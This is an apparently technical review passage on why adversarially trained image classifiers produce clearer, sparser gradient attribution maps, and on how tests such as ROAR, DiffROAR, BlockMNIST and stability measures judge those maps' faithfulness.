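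Suppose a linear model scores two-pixel images in which both pixels have the same value $t$, and the correct score is also $t$. The weights (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) both give this score on every image, so they are equally accurate. Their squared lengths are 13 and 0.5, and a penalty on the gradient selects (0.5, 0.5), which points along the line of possible images. An attacker who can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1 can shift the score by 3.6 with the first set of weights, but only by 0.7 with the second.

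The evidence for real networks comes from experiments. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 using several robust training methods, including PGD with $\ell_2$ budgets, at increasing strengths and with ten random seeds. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs it. This gave 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072.

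With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, until off-manifold sensitivity was the lower of the two. At high training strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. This fits the argument that only on-manifold robustness trades off against accuracy.

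The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are 2,944 off-manifold directions and only 128 on-manifold ones. If a network responds equally to small on-manifold and off-manifold changes of the same length, about 96% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold. For half of it to lie on the manifold, the network's response to off-manifold changes would have to be about a fifth as large as its response to on-manifold ones ($\sqrt{128/2{,}944}\approx0.21$). A network could therefore respond more strongly to on-manifold changes and still have a gradient that points mostly away from realistic images.

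### Too much robustness

To measure how clear the gradients look, Srinivas and colleagues compared the classifier's gradient with the score, the direction in pixel space in which an image becomes more probable. They computed the score from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They measured how similar the gradient and the score look with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an AlexNet and matches human judgements of similarity well.

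On CIFAR-10, the similarity between the gradient and the score rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. The pattern was the same on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Srinivas and colleagues say the most strongly trained networks have excessive robustness. These networks ignore even changes that should alter the label, so they lose accuracy, and their gradients no longer resemble the score. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network should be no more robust than the best possible classifier, and point out that standard benchmarks don't distinguish between robustness on and off the manifold.

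They also make a claim about which pixels a clear gradient should mark. For the best possible classifier, when all classes are equally common,

$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid k)$$

Anything that contributes equally to every class cancels in the subtraction. If the background were independent of the label, the gradient would be zero there and only the object would show.

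To test this idea, they placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit, where it gave no information about the label. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust ResNet-18.

In photographs, the background is seldom independent of the label, and Srinivas and colleagues accept that a dataset with many diverse classes may have no such independent background at all. If nearly every boat in the data is on water, the water helps predict the label, and the gradient of even the best classifier would highlight it. Off-manifold robustness therefore does not imply that a clear gradient stays on the object.

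Their similarity test could not settle this either, because the score for a class describes the whole image, so a gradient that reproduced the background as well as the object could match it well. They describe the score as only a stand-in for the best classifier's gradient, which nobody can compute for photographs.

### Fewer pixels with large attributions

A map may also look clear because most of it is nearly blank. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measure this with the Gini index, which economists use for unequal incomes. Sort the $d$ attribution magnitudes from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(d)}$. Then

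$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the magnitudes. Four pixels with attributions (1, 1, 1, 1) have an index of 0, (1, 1, 2, 6) gives 0.4 and (0, 0, 1, 9) gives 0.7. The maximum, for a single non-zero pixel, is $1-1/d$. Multiplying all the values by a constant doesn't change the index, and neither does shuffling the pixels, so a few scattered dots can score as high as a neat outline.

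Chalasani and colleagues first explain why adversarial training should increase sparsity in a linear classifier. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score for the correct label by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Training against this attacker pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, while the data push each weight away from zero in proportion to its input's strength, or average association with the label. With a budget of 0.1, the weight of an input with strength 0.05 shrinks on average, while the weight of an input with strength 0.3 can grow.

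The theorem describes the expected change in a single training step, not the final network. It also applies only to groups of inputs that are independent of all the others once the label is known, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph don't meet that condition. For a linear classifier, though, the step from weights to attribution maps is exact. Integrated Gradients is then proportional to $(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$, so an input with a weight near zero gets an attribution near zero.

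Chalasani and colleagues then measured the Gini index of Integrated Gradients in networks trained under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For comparison, they trained other networks on clean data with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, a standard way to make weights sparse. The table gives the change in the index from ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Data | Classifier | Adversarial training | Penalty on weights |
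|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | +0.081 (0.57%) | +0.022 (1.51%) |
| MNIST | Convolutional | +0.06 (0.8%) | +0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | +0.06 (4.7%) | +0.008 (3.4%) |
| Mushroom | Linear | +0.06 (2.5%) | +0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spambase | Linear | +0.17 (0.9%) | +0.15 (0.1%) |

For the linear classifiers, which sort mushrooms and emails from tables of features, the two procedures work about equally well, as the theory suggests. For the convolutional networks, the penalty on the weights works much less well, so sparse weights probably don't explain why the maps of deep networks are sparse. The CIFAR-10 result also needed a perturbation budget of only one brightness step in 255.

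### A penalty on the gradient

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in the gradient instead of the weights. Near an image, an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\epsilon$ can change a smooth output $f$ by about $\epsilon\|\nabla f\|_1$, which is the linear result with derivatives in place of weights. For an $\ell_2$ attack, the change is about $\epsilon\|\nabla f\|_2$. Adversarial training thus resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, or its $\ell_2$ norm for $\ell_2$ attacks.

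The norm used to limit the attack affects which pixels get a large derivative. Suppose that two images from different classes differ by (2, 1), and the score has to change by 1 between them. The gradients (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.2) both achieve this. Their $\ell_1$ norms are 0.5 and 0.6, so training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks favours the first gradient, which uses only one pixel. Their $\ell_2$ norms are 0.5 and about 0.45, so training against $\ell_2$ attacks favours the second, which uses both pixels in proportion to how much each differs between the images.

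Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class problems and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the numbers of training images and hidden neurons grow without limit, while the attack budget and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink to zero at matched rates. A subsequence of the optimal networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

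$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here $\mu$ is the density of the data, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the Barron semi-norm, a measure of complexity that weight decay keeps small. The constant $\alpha$ is the limit of the ratio of weight decay to attack budget. When several classifiers are equally good on the data, adversarial training therefore selects one with a small average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient and low complexity.

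They illustrate this selection with points in a plane, where both labels are equally likely throughout a central square, so the boundary can cross the square anywhere without affecting accuracy. Ordinary training produced a wiggly boundary. With training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient there depended on only one of the two inputs. With training against $\ell_2$ attacks, the boundary ran roughly diagonally.

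The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that coincides with the usual kind only for particular losses. It also offers little guidance for realistic amounts of data. Lunk and colleagues suggest, as one choice of rates, setting both the budget and the weight decay to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ images. The quantity $(\ln n)^{3/2}/n^{1/6}$ must then be close to zero, but it is about 5 for the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet and drops below 1 only beyond $10^{13}$ images. The proof does not specify its constants, so these values do not estimate the error, but ImageNet is clearly far from the limit.

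### Measured sparsity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lunk and colleagues also measured deeper networks, which the theorem does not cover. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with different budgets, using five random seeds per budget, and used existing robust ResNet-50s for ImageNet. On both datasets, larger budgets gave gradients with a smaller average $\ell_1$ norm and a larger share of entries below a fixed threshold. Even small budgets, which left clean accuracy about the same, had this effect. For an ImageNet network with a budget of 1/255, very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely close to it.

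A fixed threshold is a weak test of sparsity, since halving the whole gradient also moves more entries below it. Lunk and colleagues therefore report Hoyer's measure too, which ignores scale:

$$H(v)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

Hoyer's measure of sparsity is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero. It also rose with the $\ell_\infty$ budget on both datasets, so the gradients became sparser as well as smaller. Changing the weight decay barely affected it. When the ResNet-18s were trained under $\ell_2$ attacks instead, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient still changed with the budget, but Hoyer's measure stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is good evidence that the extra sparsity comes from the $\ell_\infty$ budget and not from robustness as such.

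For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, Hoyer's measure of gradient sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. Gaussian noise with the same number of entries (3,072) would score about 0.21. The robust networks' gradients are therefore sparser than those of the ordinary networks, but no sparser than noise. If they look clearer, the reason must be where the large entries fall, and neither Hoyer's measure nor the Gini index depends on that.

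Lunk and colleagues also computed gradients for wrong labels. The robust ResNet-50s gave sparser and more structured maps than the vanilla network even for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that a clear outline can appear whether or not the network detects evidence for the label.

### Other attack norms and larger budgets

The three explanations lead to different expectations when the attack changes.

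| Explanation | $\ell_2$ attacks | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Larger budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Gradient more like the image | Gradient concentrated on the largest input values | Better alignment, unless bias terms take over |
| Off-manifold robustness | Gradient closer to the manifold | Probably the same | Clearer up to a point, then worse |
| Sparsity | No sparser | Sparser | Sparser in experiments, while the theorem covers only vanishing budgets |

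The alignment entry for $\ell_\infty$ attacks extends Etmann and colleagues' argument, which uses Euclidean distance and leaves other norms as an open question. In the maximum norm, the distance to a linear boundary is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_1$. For the image (3, 4), weights equal to the image now give a distance of only 25/7, or about 3.6, while the weights (0, 1), which use just the brighter pixel, give 4. A linear classifier that is as robust as possible to $\ell_\infty$ attacks thus has a sparse gradient, and the alignment and sparsity explanations agree in this case.

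*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Networks trained under $\ell_2$ attacks were better at emphasising important features, while those trained under $\ell_\infty$ attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones. We would expect this if $\ell_\infty$ training pushes weak features towards zero.

However, sparsity can't be the general reason that robust networks' gradients look clear. Srinivas and colleagues found clear gradients in networks trained under $\ell_2$ attacks, and Lunk and colleagues found that such training doesn't increase sparsity by Hoyer's measure. The robust ResNet-50 in the twelve-network comparison was probably also trained this way, given the $\ell_2$ budget that Chen and colleagues describe. Its advantage in localisation is more likely to come from alignment or off-manifold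 robustness than from sparsity.

Testing very large perturbation budgets would further help distinguish between the explanations. Srinivas and colleagues' results imply that gradients become less recognisable once robust training damages accuracy, while sparsity may well keep increasing. Measuring recognisability and sparsity on the same networks would show whether the sparsest maps are still the clearest.

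### What remains unproved for deep networks

The exact results for deep convolutional networks describe a given network, however it was trained. The split of a logit into an image part and a bias part holds for any ReLU network, and the theorem about off-manifold noise holds for any differentiable one. Neither implies that adversarial training will produce small bias terms or a gradient along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this and rely on experiments. Results about training itself cover linear classifiers or, in the limit, networks with one hidden layer.

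The theories also make incompatible assumptions about the data. Srinivas and colleagues assume that images lie on a thin surface in an otherwise almost empty space. Lunk and colleagues' theorem requires a positive density of data everywhere in the region it covers, which rules out such a surface. Both assumptions can be useful idealisations, but the two proofs cannot simply be combined into a single explanation. None of the three explanations shows whether the bright pixels are the ones that determine the network's output, which requires separate tests of faithfulness.

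### Shapes and textures

Robust networks may also show clearer outlines because they rely more on shape, as they did when classifying images whose shape and texture conflicted. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) had used the same kind of image to show that ordinary CNNs depend heavily on texture. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) cut images into a grid of patches and shuffled them, which breaks up outlines but keeps local texture. In most of their experiments, this reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than that of ordinary ones, especially after training with stronger attacks. With the finest grid, 8 × 8, all the networks did about equally badly, probably because the low-resolution images had lost too much information. The preference for shape doesn't seem to come from individual neurons,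 since Chen and colleagues found that those in robust networks were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased.

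## Do clearer gradients mark the pixels the network uses?

A network's predictions do not determine the gradients of its logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this by adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{z_y+g}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+g}}=p_y$$

$$\nabla_x(z_y+g)=\nabla_x z_y+\nabla_x g$$

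The probabilities stay the same on every image, so the two networks have the same accuracy on any test. But the logit gradient gains the term $\nabla_x g$, which can be anything. The two final layers that Gairola and colleagues constructed are a special case, in which $g$ is a weighted sum of the network's last features.

The gradient of the loss does not change, because any such shift cancels in the gradient of the probability $p_y$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, and the gradient of $\log p_y$ is the gradient of $p_y$ divided by $p_y$. The probability and the log-probability therefore give the same map apart from an overall factor. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports preliminary tests, mainly with GradCAM, in which the two hardly differed, as expected.

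Loss gradients have a different weakness, in that they can change a lot while the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Adversarial training doesn't rule out this ripple or the earlier construction with $g$. Its loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain $g$, and the ripple raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.001.

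Both constructions are deliberate. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), a VGG-19 is altered so that heatmaps computed from the logit keep highlighting the upper left corner, while those computed from the probability are unchanged. Nothing in ordinary training pushes a network toward so extreme an effect, but training may produce a milder one, as it probably did in the final layers that Gairola and colleagues trained with cross-entropy.

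Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients have any recognisable structure when the predictions don't require it. If all classes are equally common, $e^{z_k(x)}$ can be read as the network's unnormalised density of images of class $k$. The logit gradient is then the score of that density, the direction in which an image of that class becomes more probable. On this reading, a clear gradient of the "boat" logit shows what the network has learned about how boats look, which may not be what it uses to tell boats from other things.

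The same problem affects tests that delete pixels and record the drop in a logit, including Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion score, because $g$ can change that drop too. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Remove and retrain

A network may lose accuracy after pixels are deleted only because it has never trained on masked images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a procedure called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method and replaces the highest-ranked fraction with the average colour. It then trains a network of the same architecture from random weights on the masked training images and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. A larger loss of accuracy counts in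 favour of the attribution method.

Retraining changes the results substantially. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of ImageNet pixels at random, a ResNet-50 trained on complete images labelled 0.5% of the masked test images correctly. Networks trained on masked images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for networks trained and tested on complete images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore did not come from lost information.

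They also tried an artificial problem with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. When they removed inputs according to the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless ones first, a model that was not retrained lost accuracy early on, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

On ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food, Gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradient maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, were clearly better. The tests used ordinary ResNet-50s, so they don't show whether robust training would improve the plain gradient.

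### DiffROAR on standard and robust networks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested exactly that. They changed the measure as well, because the accuracy lost by removing the top pixels does not show whether the bottom pixels would have mattered just as much. Their version keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in one copy of the dataset and only the bottom $k$% in another, and trains new networks on each:

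$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that a new network learns more about the label from pixels with small gradients than from pixels with large ones.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the logit gradient. They used networks with two fully connected hidden layers for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. They trained the robust versions on PGD attacks with $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budgets of several sizes.

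Results for the standard networks varied by dataset. Their gradients scored above zero on SVHN and about the same as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the scores were negative whenever the images kept fewer than about 40% of their pixels, which means the gradients identified informative pixels less well than a random ranking.

Robust networks did much better on all four datasets, and training with a larger perturbation budget raised the score further. The pattern held for other CNNs. With 20% of pixels kept, standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11 scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while versions trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 6/255 scored about 15.

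The logit shift cannot explain this difference, because Shah and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 with the gradient of the loss. The pattern also held when they filled the removed pixels with noise instead of zeros. Without retraining, however, the standard fully connected networks also had positive scores, so the contrast with robust networks was less consistent.

### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

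Nobody knows for certain which pixels in a photograph carry the information about its label. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which those pixels are known. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the label.

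Standard and robust networks both labelled 99.99% of test images correctly. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the null block, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The result was the same with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues call the false highlights feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image marks places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on a version of the data with the digit always at the top, and the gradients did not highlight the null block. Since nothing else about the task had changed, the digit's varying position must have caused the highlights.

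The ResNet-18 was sensitive to the digit's position, even though convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere. Networks trained with the digit at the top were only about 55% accurate when it moved to the bottom.

A simplified version of the task shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten values, all zero except for one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have an equally large gradient in all five positions. In their experiments, standard networks showed the same gradient pattern. Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.35 had a large gradient only at the nonzero position.

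A small calculation suggests why the attack has this effect. The score $f(x)=x_1+\dots+x_5$ labels every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 in all five positions. An attacker who may change each value by 0.35 can reduce a score of 1 to

$$1-5\times0.35=-0.75$$

and flip the label. To prevent this, the network can pass each value through a function that ignores anything between −0.35 and 0.35:

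$$h(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.35)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t-0.35)$$

The score is now 0.65, and the attacker can only reduce it to 0.30, so the label doesn't change. The slope of $h$ is 1 at the filled position and 0 at the four empty ones, so the threshold that stops the attack also removes the leakage.

In this example, each gradient describes its own network correctly. The first network would respond to a small change at an empty position, and the second would not. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage describes what would happen if the image were different. But they object that people use attribution maps to see which part of the actual image led to the label, and the highlights in the null block are misleading for that purpose.

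Measuring contribution instead of sensitivity solves the problem in the ten-value example, because multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero at every empty position. But the null block in BlockMNIST is not empty, and in standard networks it was highlighted by both Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. Zeroing the whole null block hardly ever changed the predicted label, but the occlusion maps suggest that it did affect the logits. None of these methods showed leakage in the robust networks.

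This benefit is wider than in the twelve-network comparison, where robust training gave perturbation-based methods no significant gain. The two tasks are very different, and a drawing with one informative half may be a much easier case than a photograph.

### Does a better gradient cost accuracy?

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) tested how the gradient changes as the attack used in training gets stronger. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 many times, raising the attack's $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ bound in small steps. They ranked pixels by the loss gradient, or by its product with the input, and scored each ranking with ROAR and with keep-and-retrain (KAR). KAR removes the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good ranking should lose little accuracy. Both scores are areas measured relative to a random ranking.

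Scores rose strongly with the budget, except for the loss gradients of $\ell_2$-trained networks under KAR. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave better scores than the gradient alone. Because clean accuracy falls as the budget grows, scores also fell almost steadily as accuracy rose, with the same exception. Kim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and gradient interpretability.

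The data show a trade-off within adversarial training, where the budget drives both quantities. They don't show that accuracy itself harms the gradient, and the experiments of Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that it need not. Those experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and four kinds of training:

| Training | Accuracy | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | Baseline |
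| Penalty on the gradient's length | 76.6% | Better |
| Logit gradient trained towards the score of the data | 72.2% | Better |
| Logit gradient trained away from it | 74.9% | Worse |

They judged the maps by replacing the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measuring the remaining accuracy without retraining. The network in the last row lost 3.1 points of accuracy and got worse maps, while the gradient penalty improved the maps and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The accuracy lost in getting a better gradient, if any, therefore depends on the method used.

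The networks Kim and colleagues used also limit the result. Their CNN was only 73.6% accurate with ordinary training, far below what a ResNet reaches on CIFAR-10, and making a network robust may reduce its accuracy more when the network is small.

### What a retrained network can show

ROAR and DiffROAR measure how much a new network can learn from the pixels that remain, but the original network may have used something else. For example, a faithful map for the network that recognises boats by the water around them marks the water. Once the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognise hulls and be nearly as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score.

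Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they set out to explain. They argue that a large drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original model, but that a small drop is ambiguous because the same information may exist elsewhere in the image. Shah and colleagues rely on evidence that networks of the same architecture learn similar features across training runs.

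That evidence is weaker when the original network is robust. If the new network is trained in the ordinary way, it may rely on texture that the robust network has learned not to use. A high DiffROAR score then shows that the robust network's gradient marks pixels from which an ordinarily trained network can learn the label. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the robust network uses those pixels.

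Srinivas and Fleuret took the gradient maps of all four CIFAR-100 networks and used each set to choose which pixels to remove from the images given to the ordinary network. The maps from the network with the gradient penalty, and from the one trained towards the score, predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradient did. Perhaps all four networks relied on much the same pixels and the ordinary network's gradient was too noisy to show them. In any case, a map can do well on a removal test without containing any information specific to the network under test.

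Song, Cha and Seo make the same point directly against ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026). Seo also co-wrote the 2019 study of attack strength. They start with two ways of removing pixels that ignore the network. One removes single pixels at random, and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs.

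| Share of pixels removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the scattered pixels because a large hole can remove the whole bird, while scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels. Yet neither choice of pixels is based on any information about a network.

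A map that produces connected holes therefore has an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several attribution methods before running ROAR on three datasets. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant that fills in the removed pixels differently. Among unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

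They tested no robust networks, but the bias could well affect the earlier results. Kim and colleagues describe the gradients of $\ell_2$-trained networks as smooth and those of $\ell_\infty$-trained networks as sparse and discontinuous. At the same accuracy, the $\ell_2$-trained networks scored better under ROAR, as a bias toward smooth maps would produce, but the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks did better under KAR.

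DiffROAR is probably less exposed to this problem, since it compares two masks from the same map. It is still partly exposed, because a map's highest-ranked pixels may form a patch while its lowest-ranked ones are scattered across the image. A new network would then learn more from the scattered pixels than their low ranking implies, which could partly explain why standard ResNets had negative scores.

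A simple control would be to blur the vanilla network's maps until they are as smooth as the robust network's and then repeat both tests. A second would be to test an edge filter, which Hooker and colleagues used as a baseline but the two studies of robust networks did not. If outlines computed without any network scored as well as a robust network's gradient, the score would be evidence about the photographs rather than the network.

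BlockMNIST avoids these problems because it tests whether the bright pixels lie in the block with the digit, which requires no new network. It is the best evidence that robust training can make a gradient more faithful as well as clearer, though so far only for handwritten digits, not photographs.

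## Stability and human ratings of maps from adversarially trained networks

An attribution map is hard to rely on if it changes whenever someone adds a little noise to the image, or if its users can't make sense of it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi tested the maps of vanilla and adversarially trained networks for both problems. They also tested adversarially trained networks with an extra smoothing block. The block takes the feature maps $A$ of an early layer, blurs each one with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal G$ that covers 3 × 3 cells, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the originals:

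$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G(A)\big)$$

The block is meant to reduce abrupt changes in the feature maps, because these changes may cause abrupt changes in the input gradient. Bhusal and colleagues support this idea by analyzing a single-layer model, $f(x)=H(w^\top x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$, which changes slowly if $H$ curves gently. But this gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the attribution map can change in brightness but not in pattern. In deep networks the pattern does change, so the case for smoothing depends on the experiments.

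### Sparser maps with mixed results on stability

Bhusal and colleagues used a small CNN for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. For each dataset, they averaged the map scores over 1,000 test images that all three trained versions of the network labelled correctly. Each cell below gives the results for vanilla training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. The last two rows are for the Gradient method.

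| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |
| Sparsity (Gini index, higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

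Adversarial training made the maps sparser, as in earlier experiments, but its effect on stability depended on the measure. To measure input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input without changing the predicted label, then recomputed the map. They compared the two maps by structural similarity, which is based on brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical maps. Adversarially trained networks produced more stable maps than vanilla networks on all three datasets, and smoothing improved stability further.

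Relative output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output. With $\phi$ for the map and $z$ for the logits, it is

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum is over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted label, and the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel. A large value means the map changed a lot while the logits changed little. Adversarial training made this score worse on every dataset, for both Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves sparsity and input-side stability but reduces output-side stability.

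The benefit of smoothing depends heavily on the dataset, the filter and the attribution method. For Gradient, smoothing recovered about 65% of the loss in output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on ImageNette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10. Moving the block to a later layer of the CIFAR-10 network removed that gain. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter gave Gradient a better score than in the vanilla network (10.01), but gave Integrated Gradients its worst score of any version tested (11.94).

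We can learn little about robust networks from the ImageNette results, because the adversarially trained network labelled only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, and guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Adversarial training lowered this network's clean accuracy by 25.5 points and barely changed the sparsity of its Gradient maps. The training attack may have been part of the problem, because its step size was 2/255 and its budget only 1/255. Each step therefore pushed every input with a non-zero gradient to the edge of the budget, and the attack could not search the space in between.

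### What stability tests measure

Noise tests may have a built-in bias towards robust networks. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. If noise changes the network's output considerably, a faithful map should change too, and it then scores worse on the test because of a weakness in the network. In one of their examples, random changes of up to 0.05 per input value altered the predicted label about half the time, and changes of up to 0.06 altered it 85% of the time.

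Bhusal and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by keeping only noisy images whose predicted label was unchanged. But a vanilla network's logits can still change a lot without changing the label, whereas adversarial training directly discourages such changes. Sparsity may also raise the robust networks' scores. The formula for structural similarity contains small constants that make two blank patches count as identical, so a map that is mostly blank both with and without noise gets a high score almost everywhere.

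Relative output stability probably has the opposite bias. Suppose noise changes two networks' maps by the same proportion, but changes the vanilla network's logits by 1 and the robust network's by 0.5. The robust network's score is then twice as bad because its output is more stable. On CIFAR-10, if the reported values follow the formula directly, logit changes about 9% smaller in the adversarially trained network would be enough to explain the whole difference between its score and the vanilla network's.

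Dividing each pixel's change by its value also penalizes sparse maps. If both pixels of the map (1, 1) change by 0.01, the numerator is about 0.014. The same change to the map (1, 0.01) gives a numerator of about 1, about 70 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from a pixel that a viewer would see as blank. Sparse maps avoid this penalty only if their faint pixels change proportionally less. The trade-off that Bhusal and colleagues report could therefore come largely from two measures with opposite biases.

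Kiourti and colleagues propose to compare maps only between images that the network itself treats as similar:

$$S=\big\{\tilde x:\;|z_y(x)-z_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\;\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho\big\}$$

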